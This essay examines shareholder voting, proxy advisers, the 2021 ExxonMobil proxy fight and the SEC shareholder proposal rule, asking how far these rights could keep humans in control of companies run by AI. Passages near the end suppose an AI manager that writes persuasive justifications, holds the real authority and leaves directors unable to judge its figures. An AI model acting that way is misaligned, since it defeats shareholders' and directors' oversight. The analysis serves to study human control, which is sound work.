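# Shareholder voting and stewardship as human control over firms run by AI

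## How shareholders control a company, and which steps AI now performs

Shareholders supply a company's capital, receive its dividends and elect its board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and oversees the business. They do not run the company themselves. To control the people who do, they can vote, put proposals to a shareholders' meeting, talk to management, sell their shares or go to court. Voting, proposing and talking are together called *shareholder voice*, as opposed to selling. When an investment manager monitors companies, talks to them and votes on behalf of clients, this is usually called *stewardship*.

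These rights developed in companies that humans managed. Investors now delegate part of their voting to AI systems, and some lawyers and legislators have begun to plan for companies that AI systems also manage. In such a company, shareholders' rights might be among the few means of control that humans still had. How useful they would be depends partly on who exercises them today. For most shares, that is someone other than the person whose money is at stake.

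### One vote, from saver to chief executive

Early English companies required shareholders to vote in person because people considered the vote too personal to delegate. By the early 1700s, most of those companies' meetings included proxy votes, which one person casts for an absent shareholder. As companies grew, management began asking shareholders for their proxies, which gave it a new way to keep control, according to Gramitto Ricci, Greenwood and Sautter in *Shareholder Democracy Is a Corporate Governance Myth That Won’t Die*. Today the chain of delegation is much longer.

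An index fund holds every company on a list in fixed proportions. A saver who invests in one owns part of the fund, but the fund owns the shares and therefore has the votes. The saver can choose which fund to buy and when to leave it. Some funds also offer pass-through voting, which lets savers choose, usually from a menu of policies, how the fund votes their portion of its shares. Few have taken it up. Vanguard (2026) counted 507,000 participating investors, who held $151 billion of the about $4 trillion eligible, or just under 4%.

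The fund's board hires a management company and normally has it vote the fund's shares as well as invest its money. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the "Big Three", are the largest managers of index funds. They control about 25% of the votes at companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms, as the law professor Christina Sautter writes in a post for ECGI, a corporate governance research institute. The manager writes the voting policy, chooses whether to talk to the company first, and decides whether to vote for, against or not at all. Brian Daly, who heads the investment management division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, has said of index funds and computer-driven strategies that "not voting makes sense in many situations", according to the law firm Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies*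 (2026). This is a shift in tone from a letter the Department of Labor sent in 1988, which treated the vote as part of the pension assets that a manager must look after. Many practitioners trace today's voting practices to that letter, as Daly noted in a speech printed in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*.

A manager of this kind holds thousands of companies and typically has a small stewardship team, so it buys help. Proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, read each company's filings and recommend a vote on every item. They own none of the shares, and formally they decide nothing. Some clients nevertheless follow the recommendations blindly, a habit known as "robovoting". Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) describes sharp differences in voting results according to what ISS had recommended. This is weaker evidence of power than it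 looks, since ISS may object to the same things that investors would have disliked anyway. The advisers' standard recommendations are also losing ground. Glass Lewis will drop its single benchmark policy in 2027 and move clients to policies of their own or to a choice of themes, report Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Trends*. (All three work for Innisfree, a firm that companies hire to win votes, and which does better business when votes are hard to predict.)

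Banks, brokers and a processing company pass each shareholder's completed voting instruction to the meeting, and none of them may alter it. The board writes most of the ballot by nominating candidates for its own seats and drafting the company's resolutions. Shareholders can add proposals under a federal rule, which the SEC proposed to repeal in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

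Once elected, directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, but they do not take orders from shareholders. The board hires, pays and dismisses the chief executive, and it approves mergers, dividends and new shares. The chief executive decides nearly everything else, including much of the information the board receives.

### Which votes bind and which only advise

Votes on directors are binding, but a director can fall short of a majority and stay on the board. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the default rule gives each seat to the candidate with the most votes, so an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote. Many large companies have added a rule that a director who falls short of a majority must offer to resign, and the other directors then decide whether to accept. Few directors fall short. *ProxyPulse* (2025), published by Broadridge,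 which processes most American proxy votes, reports that 473 of the 22,797 directors who stood in the 2025 season received less than 50% support. Average support in the 2026 season was about 96% as of mid-May, according to the Society for Corporate Governance (2026).

Shareholder votes on selling or merging the company are also binding, and shareholders sometimes reject a deal. In 2025 they voted down the sale of Core Scientific, a data-centre company, to CoreWeave, after an investor with 6.2% of the shares campaigned against the price. They also rejected a plan by Blackstone and management to take the outsourcing firm TaskUs private, which holders of 25% of the shares had opposed. Crozier and colleagues describe both cases. But under Delaware law the board must approve a merger or an amendment to the charter, the company's founding document, before shareholders vote on it, so shareholders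 can block these changes but cannot initiate them. They can usually change the bylaws, the rules that rank below the charter, without the board's consent.

Federal law requires listed companies to hold an advisory "say-on-pay" vote on executive pay at least every three years, but a board that loses the vote may still pay the money. Average support was 92% in the 2026 season to mid-May, according to the Society for Corporate Governance. Shareholders have been less supportive of "golden parachutes", the payments executives receive when their company is bought. Average support for these fell from about 86% in 2024 to about 74% in 2026, and a record ten votes failed, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026).

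Losing an advisory vote at least makes shareholders' discontent public, and it can have other consequences. About 12% of the companies that lost a say-on-pay vote in 2025 have attracted an activist investor so far in 2026, compared with a usual rate of about 5%. The vote may not be the cause, since a company whose shareholders rebel over pay often has other troubles that would attract an activist anyway.

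Most shareholder proposals are also requests, so the board does not have to act even if a majority votes in favour. Average support was only 27.9% in the 2026 season, up from 24.3% the year before (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). So shareholders can block a few large decisions and replace the people who make all the others, but they have no binding vote on prices, research programmes or staff numbers.

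### Selling and suing

An owner who dislikes how a company behaves can sell their shares. The company loses no money directly, because another investor pays for the shares, but if enough owners sell, the price falls. Raising capital then costs the company more, the executives' own shares lose value, and a buyer may take over the firm and replace its management. An index fund cannot threaten a single company this way, because it must hold the companies in its index. The Big Three's index funds can therefore only vote, press management for changes, or go to court.

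Shareholders can sue in two ways. They can claim for harm done to themselves, for instance if false statements led them to overpay for their shares. They can also bring a *derivative* suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Before bringing a derivative suit in Delaware, shareholders must ask the board to sue or show why asking would be useless. Delaware courts also decline to second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly, with proper information and without a conflict of interest. Lawsuits can therefore address disloyalty and serious neglect, but they offer little protection against a strategy that is merely bad, and they come after the damage is done.

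### Ownership without control

The classic account of why these powers tend to disappoint is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. It describes how ownership had become separated from control in large American corporations. Shares were spread among thousands of people, each holding too few to have any influence, while salaried managers with little stock of their own ran the business. Berle and Means's favourite example was the telephone company AT&T. Dissent's *The Corporation in America* summarises the book as saying that stockholders had become passive and that their one real power was to sell. Fear of losing the shareholders' confidence might restrain managers, but only very imperfectly.

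In *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, Means (1931) divides ownership into an interest in an enterprise and power over it. People treat the two as one because the same person has usually had both, but different people can hold them. In Means's example, a child who owns a business may have a very large interest in it but almost no power over it.

Someone who has power over a company without a financial interest in it is the owner's agent. The owner then has an *agency problem*, the economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests. A chief executive may prefer a larger company to a more profitable one, or may prefer an easy job to pursuing either goal. The owner can watch the agent, tie the agent's pay to results, or threaten dismissal. Each of these takes money or effort and depends on information that comes largely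 from the agent.

Share ownership is less scattered than it was when Berle and Means described it in 1932. Institutions such as funds and pension schemes now hold 71% of the shares that Broadridge tracks, and an investor with 8% of a company can get its chief executive on the phone. But these institutions are themselves agents, investing on behalf of savers. *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that concentration "does not eliminate agency costs; it relocates them". A saver now has one agency problem with the company's managers and another with the fund manager who is supposed to watch them.

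### Why small owners do not vote

Suppose someone owns $10,000 of shares in a company worth $100 billion, and a coming vote, if it goes the right way, would raise the company's value by 1%. That is a gain of $1 billion for all shareholders together. This owner holds one ten-millionth of the company and would get $100 of it. The $100 depends on the vote going the right way, however, and the owner's own ballot matters only if it tips the result. Put the chance of that at 1 in 10,000, which is generous for so small a holding, and the expected gain from voting is

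$$\$100{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \frac{\$10{,}000}{\$100{,}000{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \$0.01$$

One cent is worth less than the time it takes to read the first page of a proxy statement. The owner does better not to vote and to collect the $100 if others vote well. Economists call this *rational apathy*. The same reasoning applies to every small owner, even those who are diligent and care about the outcome, so a vote worth $1 billion to shareholders as a whole can take place with hardly any of them having studied it.

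A large manager gains more by this calculation, though less than one might expect. Suppose a fund manager holds 8% of the same company for its clients and charges them 0.03% a year. The right result would earn the clients $80 million and raise the manager's fees by $24,000 a year. The manager's expected gain from voting is smaller still, because the vote might have gone the same way without it. Even $24,000 would not pay for one analyst, which helps to explain why managers have small teams and rely on proxy advisers.

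Turnout roughly fits the theory. Retail holders (individuals with brokerage accounts) voted 28.0% of their shares in 2025, down from 30.1% in 2021. Institutions, many of which regard voting as part of their duty to clients, voted 76.6%, down from 83.0%. Broadridge attributes the institutional decline mainly to smaller institutions voting less at small companies. Retail holders had 29% of the shares, so at these rates they cast only about 13% of the votes. In 2026 they owned 6 billion more shares than the year before and voted 2 billion more, according to Randall. That is one extra vote for every three extra shares, which suggests that their turnout rate has not changed much.

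A one-cent reward helps explain why turnout is low, but 28% is much higher than that reward alone would lead us to expect. Some individuals have large holdings, and some presumably vote from habit or because they think an owner should.

### Where AI already works in the chain

By 2026, AI was in use at most of the steps where somebody reads documents and forms a view, starting with the owners' own voting decisions. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* describes investors, from large asset managers to retail shareholders, who use generative AI to decide how to vote as well as to get information. This could change whether small shareholders bother to vote, because an assistant that read the papers and voted for a fraction of a cent would make even the $10,000 holder's ballot worth casting. Checking the assistant's work would take as much of the owner's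 time as ever and would still be worth only about a cent, so turnout could rise a lot without shareholders paying any more attention to what they vote on.

The asset manager JPMorgan has stopped relying on outside proxy advisers and built an AI-driven platform for its voting. Proxywise AI, a start-up, ran pilots in the 2026 season with one asset owner and one large asset manager, alongside their existing procedures. *Artificial Intelligence Explainer*, from the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, describes a method in which machine learning extracts the data and an algorithm applies the client's policy to produce voting instructions. Human analysts then check these instructions for obvious errors and unusual cases.

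The SEC accepts much of this. In January 2026, SEC official Daly said that investment advisers can use AI to help with voting decisions, but that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). This is one official's guidance and is not binding as a rule would be. Electronic systems carried the ballots for over 96% of voted shares in the 2026 season, according to Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings* (2026). This automation takes no control from shareholders, because the carrier has no choice to make.

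Legal requirements for human involvement are firmer at the company's end of the chain. No law requires savers, at the other end, to do anything. Delaware law allows only natural persons to sit on a company's board, and federal law requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. Both rules attach a person's name to the decision but leave open how much of the reading, analysis and drafting behind it an AI system may do.

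The whole chain could therefore conceivably run with very little human judgment. An AI assistant would pick the saver's voting policy, and a model at the fund manager would apply it. The directors elected this way would work from papers prepared by an AI manager, a system that does the job of the chief executive and staff. The saver would still own the shares and receive the dividends, much as Means's child still owned the business. What control would the saver still have if every link below them were automated?

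## ExxonMobil: what a contested board election can change

Shareholders use their votes most powerfully when they elect their own candidates to the board against the wishes of the current directors. The contest is called a *proxy fight* because both sides ask shareholders for their proxies, the right to vote on their behalf. In 2021 a new fund with 0.02% of the shares fought one at the oil company ExxonMobil and won three of the twelve seats. Humans ran the company and decided how to vote, so the case gives some idea of what shareholders can achieve in favourable conditions.

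### How 0.02% of the shares won three seats

The fund, Engine No. 1, opened in December 2020 with about $250 million in assets, according to *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021). Within a week it wrote to Exxon's board and announced that it would nominate four directors. It owned 944,044 of Exxon's 4.23 billion shares and expected to spend about $30 million on the campaign. Sharfman (2022) writes in *The Illusion of Success*, a critique of the campaign, that the stake was worth less than $40 million. He also cites an estimate that Exxon spent $35 million defending itself.

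As an investment in Exxon shares, this made little sense. For a holder of 0.0223% to earn back $30 million, the value of the whole company would have to rise by

$$\frac{\$30{,}000{,}000}{0.000223} \approx \$135 \text{ billion}$$

which was roughly half of what Exxon was worth at the time of the vote. Engine No. 1 had other ways to profit. It reserved the right to ask Exxon for its costs if it won, and a famous victory is good advertising for a new fund. It soon announced an exchange-traded fund with the ticker symbol VOTE.

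Engine No. 1's *Schedule 14A* (2021), the document it sent to shareholders, opens with Exxon's financial performance, although much of the press treated the contest as a climate campaign. Exxon's total return had trailed those of BP, Chevron, Shell and Total over three, five and ten years. Engine No. 1 said this was because Exxon had pursued higher production at the expense of returns and failed to prepare for uncertain demand for oil. It wanted Exxon to fund only projects that would break even at lower oil prices, tie executive pay more closely to results, and seriously consider clean energy.

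Engine No. 1 also wanted directors who knew the industry. The existing board's lack of executive-level oil and gas experience may have contributed to investors' dissatisfaction, according to MSCI's *Exxon Mobil* (2021). Engine No. 1's candidates included Gregory Goff, who had run the refiner Andeavor while its shares returned over 1,200%, and Kaisa Hietala, who had led the renewable fuels business of the Finnish company Neste. By Engine No. 1's account, Exxon never interviewed any of its four candidates. Exxon's lead director objected that they had not been chief executives of large enough companies. Exxon then appointed three new directors, two of whom had never run a large public company either.

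CalSTRS, the Californian teachers' pension fund, held over $300 million of Exxon stock and backed the slate on the day Engine No. 1 announced it, according to NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021). Exxon settled with D.E. Shaw, another hedge fund that wanted changes, and used the settlement to press Engine No. 1 to give up. But influential proxy advisers recommended at least two of the four candidates, according to Shareholder Forum's *How Exxon Lost a Board Battle With a Small Hedge* (2021). ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock and Vanguard Played Key Roles in Exxon's Shareholder Proxy Vote* (2021) reports that BlackRock voted for three and Vanguard for two. State Street supported at least two. Engine No. 1 won even though individuals, who usually side with management, reportedly held 40% of the shares, according to Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021).

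Eight of Exxon's candidates appeared on both sides' proxy cards and won easily. The contest was over the other four seats. The certified count in ExxonMobil's *Form 8-K/A* (2021) gives these totals:

| Candidate | Nominated by | Votes for (millions) | Won a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaisa Hietala | Engine No. 1 | 1,511 | Yes |
| Gregory Goff | Engine No. 1 | 1,426 | Yes |
| Alexander Karsner | Engine No. 1 | 1,218 | Yes |
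| Steven Kandarian | Exxon | 1,173 | Yes |
| Douglas Oberhelman | Exxon | 1,145 | No |
| Wan Zulkiflee | Exxon | 1,100 | No |
| Samuel Palmisano | Exxon | 1,098 | No |
| Anders Runevad | Engine No. 1 | 295 | No |

BlackRock held 6.6% of Exxon, according to Bloomberg's *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist*. That was about 279 million votes. If BlackRock had voted for Exxon's full slate instead, Hietala would have fallen to about 1,231 million votes, Palmisano, the weakest of Exxon's four, would have risen to about 1,377 million, and all three dissidents would have lost. This assumes that BlackRock used Engine No. 1's card, which did not list the four directors Engine No. 1 wanted to remove. Engine No. 1 supplied the candidates and the argument, but BlackRock's decision was probably enough to settle the result.

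### What Exxon did afterwards

Exxon's shareholders have done very well since the contested election. In its proxy statement, ExxonMobil (2026) reports an annualised return of 29% over five years, ahead of all its large oil-company rivals. At that rate, $100 grows to about $357 in five years.

The election did not bring the move away from oil that some had hoped for. In May 2024 Exxon completed a $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, which more than doubled its production in the Permian Basin of Texas. *The Revolution That Wasn’t* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, presents the deal as an ironic way to mark the vote's third anniversary. Exxon did make some climate commitments. In January 2022 it set a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but this excludes emissions from burning the fuel it sells, which are most of the total.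 Engine No. 1 had criticized Exxon's earlier targets for the same omission.

It is hard to credit the new directors with the returns. The five years to 2025 began in 2020, when the pandemic had crushed demand for oil and Exxon's shares were cheap. The later rise in oil prices lifted the whole industry, so it does not explain why Exxon beat its rivals. Tighter spending, which Engine No. 1 had asked for, might explain it, but Exxon had announced deep cuts to its investment plans in November 2020, before the fund's first letter. In *Texas is home* (2026), ExxonMobil advertises more than $15 billion of cost savings, but it counts them from 2019. It had also found its very profitable oil fields off Guyana years before the campaign.

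The campaign may have had some effect before anyone voted. In January 2021 an adviser to Exxon offered to let Engine No. 1 comment on forthcoming announcements and take some credit for them. After the vote, Exxon told the investor adviser Hermes EOS that it had talked more with shareholders and made changes in response to their concerns (Hermes EOS, *ExxonMobil*, 2021). On this evidence, I think it would be too generous to credit three directors out of twelve with a strategy that management had largely begun without them.

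By 2026 Exxon's own board was nominating Hietala and Karsner, along with Kandarian, one of the four directors Engine No. 1 had tried to remove. ExxonMobil's *Summary of 2026 Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that the board's twelve candidates averaged 97.7% of the vote. Outsiders cannot tell from these results whether the two dissidents persuaded their colleagues or were persuaded by them.

### Why a repeat would be harder

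Exxon has since become more combative towards shareholders who oppose it. Companies normally ask the SEC's staff whether they may leave a proposal off the ballot, but in January 2024 Exxon sued two investor groups, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, to exclude their climate proposal. The groups withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued the case against Arjuna until June, when Arjuna's lawyer promised not to try again and Judge Mark Pittman dismissed the case, as Bloomberg's *Exxon Suit Targeting Activist Group Arjuna Tossed by Judge* (2024) reports. The judge wrote that the court sympathised with Exxon but that "its hands are tied by the Constitution" (Rives, 2024), because federal courts can decide only live disputes. He therefore made no final ruling on the proposal, and Bloomberg's *Exxon Case Dismissal Leaves Path for More Suits to Toss ESG Bids* notes that other companies can try the same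 thing. Small shareholders now know that a proposal could get them sued.

In 2025 Exxon set up a programme that lets individual shareholders, who usually support the company, give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. In a letter of 15 September, the SEC's staff said only that they would not recommend enforcement action over the programme (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, *SEC Grants No-Action Relief for Retail Voting Program*, 2025). Shareholders can apply the instruction to every vote, or to every vote except contested director elections and major deals (Jones Day, *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-its-Kind Retail Voting Program*, 2025). They receive a reminder each year and can leave the programme or override the instruction for a particular meeting (Arnold & Porter, *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program*, 2025). The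 programme does not offer a standing instruction to vote against the board.

Exxon's stated reason is low turnout. Jones Day cites the company's figure that 75% of the shares its retail investors hold go unvoted. Higher turnout may not give these shareholders more control, because they would be choosing a side before they knew the candidates or the question. They could override that choice later, but a small owner has as little reason to study whether to do so as to study a ballot.

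Holders of about 1,186 million shares did not vote in 2021. If standing instructions for all matters had covered just over 6% of those shares, Oberhelman would have beaten Karsner for the last seat the dissidents won. If they had covered about 35%, Engine No. 1 would have won no seats.

Shareholder groups asked the SEC to reconsider the programme, and one statement in As You Sow's *Shareholders Ask SEC to Reconsider ExxonMobil Program Locking in Pro-Management Vote* calls it a "dangerous precedent". A police pension fund sued, objecting in the *City of Hollywood Complaint* (2025) that holders would give the company their votes "in perpetuity". A federal judge in New Jersey had transferred the case to Texas by late August 2026 because its connection to New Jersey was too weak, according to Law360's *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit To Texas*. The transfer left open whether the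 programme is legal. Lawyers are already asking whether Delaware companies could copy it, as in Richards, Layton & Finger's *Exxon's Retail Voting Program* (2026).

There is little evidence yet of how much difference the programme has made. In May 2026 shareholders approved moving Exxon's legal home to Texas. The Texas Stock Exchange's *TXSE Welcomes Exxon Shareholder Vote to Redomicile to Texas* (2026) credits the company's "innovative approach" to retail holders, though the exchange has an obvious interest in such moves. The proportion of shares represented at the meeting rose from 72.0% in 2021 to 87.8%, but the figures are not comparable. At an uncontested meeting, brokers may vote on routine matters for clients who have sent no instructions, and those shares count as represented.

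The large fund managers have reason to be careful too. In 2021 Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors, flagged the Exxon election to its members as important. On 7 October 2026 the SEC published a report on whether this had made the members a "group". Investors who together own more than 5% of a company and agree to vote together must file a long disclosure form. Hunter (2026) writes in *SEC’s Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers* that the SEC found no violations but expressed "serious concerns". An agreement need not be explicit. If a coalition singles out an election, and its members lobby one another and then vote alike, a regulator could treat that as evidence of an agreement.

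BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street normally use a shorter form, open only to holders who do not intend to influence control. A manager could lose the right to use it by joining an organisation that promotes dissident directors, according to Almazora (2026), in *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign*. BlackRock and Vanguard had already temporarily scaled back meetings with companies in 2025, after an earlier SEC warning. Another activist fund like Engine No. 1 would need these managers' votes just as much, but they would be warier of talking to it.

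### Should shareholders have more power than this?

Legal scholars had been arguing over that question long before the Exxon vote. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard made the best-known case for *shareholder empowerment* in *The Case for Increasing Shareholder Power* (2005). He proposed letting shareholders initiate changes to a company's charter and its state of incorporation, which in Delaware need the board's consent. Shareholders could then also give themselves a say over selling the company or paying out its cash. Bebchuk's best argument is that shareholders would seldom have to use the power, because directors who know that shareholders could overrule them would take more care.

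Stephen Bainbridge of UCLA replied with *Director Primacy and Shareholder Disempowerment* (2006), a defence of *board primacy*. He drew on the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that a group can run itself by consensus if its members have the same information and interests. Bainbridge argued that shareholders differ in both, so somebody has to have authority. His strongest point is that the power to review decisions can become the power to make them. If shareholders could second-guess every important choice, they would in effect run the company, with less knowledge than the board.

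Martin Lipton, the lawyer who invented the poison pill, argues that activists press companies to borrow, buy back shares and cut research, and then sell before the damage shows. He concludes that boards need protection to invest for the long term.

A *poison pill* lets every shareholder except a hostile bidder buy new shares cheaply once the bidder's stake passes a limit. This would dilute the bidder's stake so much that no bidder will cross the limit. Airgas, an American supplier of industrial gases, shows how much power a pill gives a board. Air Products, a rival, offered $70 a share in cash. Airgas's directors said the company was worth at least $78 a share and kept the pill in place. In September 2010 shareholders elected three Air Products nominees, but Airgas elected only a third of its directors each year, so the rest of the board stayed. The three new directors then studied the company's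 plans, heard from its advisers and joined the others in rejecting the bid.

Air Products sued. In February 2011 Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for Airgas. He wrote that in his personal view the pill had served its purpose, but that precedent left the decision to a board acting in good faith and on proper information. Air Products dropped its bid. In 2015 Air Liquide agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share. Over the same period, $70 invested in the S&P 500 would have grown to about $108 before dividends. The directors turned out to be right about the price, but one case does not show that boards usually are. Shareholders who wanted to accept $70 a share in 2011 had no way to do so.

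### The evidence on activist hedge funds

Researchers can test Lipton's claim because it is about what happens to companies over time. In *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (2008), Alon Brav, Wei Jiang, Frank Partnoy and Randall Thomas studied 236 activist funds and 882 target companies between 2001 and 2006. Target shares rose about 7% more than expected from the market's movement, measured from 20 trading days before a fund disclosed its stake to 20 trading days after, and they did not fall back over the following year. The funds achieved at least part of what they wanted in about two-thirds of cases. However, a price rise over 40 days reflects what investors expect, and they may be wrong.

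In *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015), Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang therefore followed about 2,000 campaigns from 1994 to 2007 for five years each. They measured return on assets and *Tobin's Q*, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Targets were doing worse than their industry peers when the funds arrived, and they improved afterwards. The initial share price gain of about 6% did not reverse within the five years. This is strong evidence that activists do not typically leave companies worse off.

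It is weaker evidence that the activists caused the improvement, since companies performing poorly often recover by themselves. *Hedge Fund Activism and Long-Term Firm Value* (2015), by Martijn Cremers, Erasmo Giambona, Simone Sepe and Ye Wang, compares each target with a similar company that had been performing just as poorly but had attracted no activist. The companies without activists gained more value. However, researchers can match companies only on what the data record. If activists choose companies with problems that do not show up in the accounts, the targets would have done worse anyway.

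Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure found in *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions* (2019) that the smallest fifth of targets, worth $22 million on average, drove the positive long-run returns. When returns were weighted by company value, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Exxon was worth more than ten thousand times as much as those small targets. Robin Greenwood and Michael Schor, in *Investor Activism and Takeovers* (2009), traced most of the gains to targets that another company later bought. On the whole, activists do not seem to ruin companies and may help small ones, but there is little evidence that they make large companies better run.

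### What an activist has to understand

Engine No. 1 won without inside information. It compared Exxon's returns with those of four rivals, read Exxon's spending plans, and drew on nominees who had run energy businesses. Professional investors found the resulting explanation of Exxon's poor results believable, and the nominees could plausibly do better.

If an AI manager ran the company, outsiders could still see the returns. They would learn less from comparing them with rivals' returns if the rivals used the same AI model, since all the companies might make the same mistake and none would trail. An activist would probably also find it harder to explain a poor result, because that would mean faulting the decisions of a system that might know far more about the business and could write a persuasive justification for any of them.

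Better records could offset some of this. A full log of an AI manager's decisions would reveal more than board minutes do, and an activist could use its own AI system to read it. But shareholders would need a right to see the log. Engine No. 1 waited six weeks for part of the shareholder records it had requested, which were far less sensitive than a decision log would be.

Finding better people would also be a different task. Goff could point to his results at Andeavor, but few humans would have a recent record in an industry that AI systems had run for years. New directors might instead have to replace the model or change its instructions. They would also depend on the existing system for information. At Airgas, the bidder's own nominees changed sides after studying figures that came largely from management. They seem to have been right, but directors elected to challenge an AI manager might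 not be able to tell whether its figures deserved the same trust.

This also weakens Bainbridge's argument that decisions should stay with the board because it knows more than the shareholders do. If human directors understood an AI manager's decisions hardly better than shareholders did, the AI manager would hold the real authority, and protecting the board from shareholders would mostly protect the AI. But giving shareholders more power would not give them the missing knowledge.

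Shareholders can make some demands without knowing how the company works. They can vote out directors because returns are poor, or press for a sale because a buyer has offered a good price. Without that knowledge, they would find it much harder to tell bad management from bad luck, or to notice that an AI manager's excellent returns came from a risk that had not yet caused losses.

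## The US shareholder proposal rule and the plan to repeal it

Engine No. 1 expected to spend $30 million on raising a concern about a company's management, which few shareholders could afford. Since 1942, a federal rule, Rule 14a-8, has given shareholders a much cheaper way. A shareholder with as little as $2,000 of stock can put a proposal on the company's own ballot, at the company's expense, for all the other shareholders to vote on. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the rule. Nearly all of these votes are advisory, so how much shareholders would lose depends on how often boards act on them.

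### Who may propose, and what a company may leave out

To submit a proposal, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The SEC proposed these thresholds in *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2019) and adopted them in 2020. Each person may submit only one proposal per meeting, and it may not exceed 500 words, including the supporting argument. Shareholders can resubmit a failed proposal within three years only if it won at least 5% of the vote the first time, 15% the second and 25% after that.

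The company must include the proposal unless the proposal or its sponsor fails one of the rule's requirements (Posner, *SEC Proposes to Narrow Three Substantive Exclusions in the Shareholder Proposal Rule*). The rule lists 13 substantive grounds for exclusion (Gensler, 2022, *Statement by Chair Gensler on Proposed Amendments to Rule 14a-8*). For example, a company may leave out a proposal that it has already largely carried out, or one that pursues a personal grievance. The most contested ground is "ordinary business", which covers routine matters such as hiring and the choice of suppliers. The SEC's staff have long made an exception for significant questions of social policy, but they have applied it more broadly under some chairmen than others.

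That line would matter a great deal at a company run by an AI manager. The choice of model, its instructions and the decisions it may take without approval all look like operational matters, but together they would determine who runs the company. There is some precedent for treating such questions as more than routine. In January 2024 the staff refused to let Apple and Disney exclude proposals for reports on their use of AI.

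A company may also exclude a proposal that is not a proper subject for shareholders under the law of its home state. Delaware law gives the management of a company to its board, so a proposal that orders the board to act might be improper. Most proposals are therefore worded as requests. The law firm Fenwick explains that a note to the rule treats most recommendations and requests as proper, although Delaware's corporation statute does not expressly provide for non-binding proposals.

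Shareholders can also propose binding changes to the bylaws, but only within limits. In 2008 the SEC asked Delaware's Supreme Court about a bylaw proposed at the software company CA. The bylaw would have required the company to repay the campaign costs of successful dissident candidates. The court ruled that shareholders could properly vote on the subject, but that this bylaw was invalid because it could force directors to pay when doing so would breach their duties.

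### Transamerica and the reach of the rule

The leading early case began with John Gilbert, who owned 17 shares of Transamerica, a large holding company. For its 1946 meeting, he proposed, among other things, that shareholders elect the auditor and that the company send them a report of each annual meeting. Transamerica refused to include most of his proposals. Under its bylaws, shareholders could amend a bylaw only if the notice of the meeting mentioned the amendment, and the board wrote the notice.

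The SEC sued, and in 1947 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware ruled in its favour. The court held that Gilbert's proposals were proper subjects under Delaware law and that the board could not use its control of the notice to keep them from a vote. It also held that a company's bylaw could not override a power that Congress had given the SEC. In its 2026 plan, the SEC now denies that Congress gave it that power and would leave shareholder proposals to state law and, where states permit, to company bylaws.

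Gilbert's proposals were about how shareholders supervise a company. By around 1970, activists were also using the rule to raise social questions. One group of doctors wanted Dow Chemical's shareholders to vote on its napalm sales, and won an appeal against the SEC's decision to let Dow exclude the proposal. Disputes over the rule's scope have continued since. Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner, remarked in *Statement before the Open Meeting regarding Shareholder Proposals* (2007) that the SEC seemed to review its proxy rules at least once a decade. He is now the SEC's chairman and is leading the effort to repeal the rule.

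### Do advisory votes change anything?

One could compare companies where proposals passed with companies where they failed, but the two groups differ in too many other ways. Shareholders are more likely to support a proposal at a badly run company, for instance. In *The Vote Is Cast* (2012), Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe dealt with this by looking at governance proposals that passed or failed by a small margin. A company where 50.5% voted in favour should be much like one where 49.5% did, so the vote itself is the main difference between them. Investors also cannot predict a close result, so the share price should move when they learn it. The effect of passing is then the gap between the two groups' abnormal returns, meaning returns beyond what the market's movement would explain:

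$$E[\text{return} \mid \text{just over } 50\%] - E[\text{return} \mid \text{just under } 50\%] \approx 1.3\%$$

The board may still ignore a proposal that passes, or adopt one that fails. If passing raises the share price only by making adoption more likely, then

$$1.3\% \approx (\text{rise in the chance of adoption}) \times (\text{value of adoption})$$

The study estimates that adopting a provision is worth about 2.8% of the company's market value. Together the two numbers imply that narrowly passing raised the chance of adoption by roughly 46 percentage points, a large effect for a nonbinding vote. At a company worth $10 billion, 2.8% is $280 million.

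Many of these proposals sought to remove takeover defences like those at Airgas. Part of the 2.8% may therefore reflect investors' hope that the company will be sold at a premium, rather than an expectation that its managers will do better.

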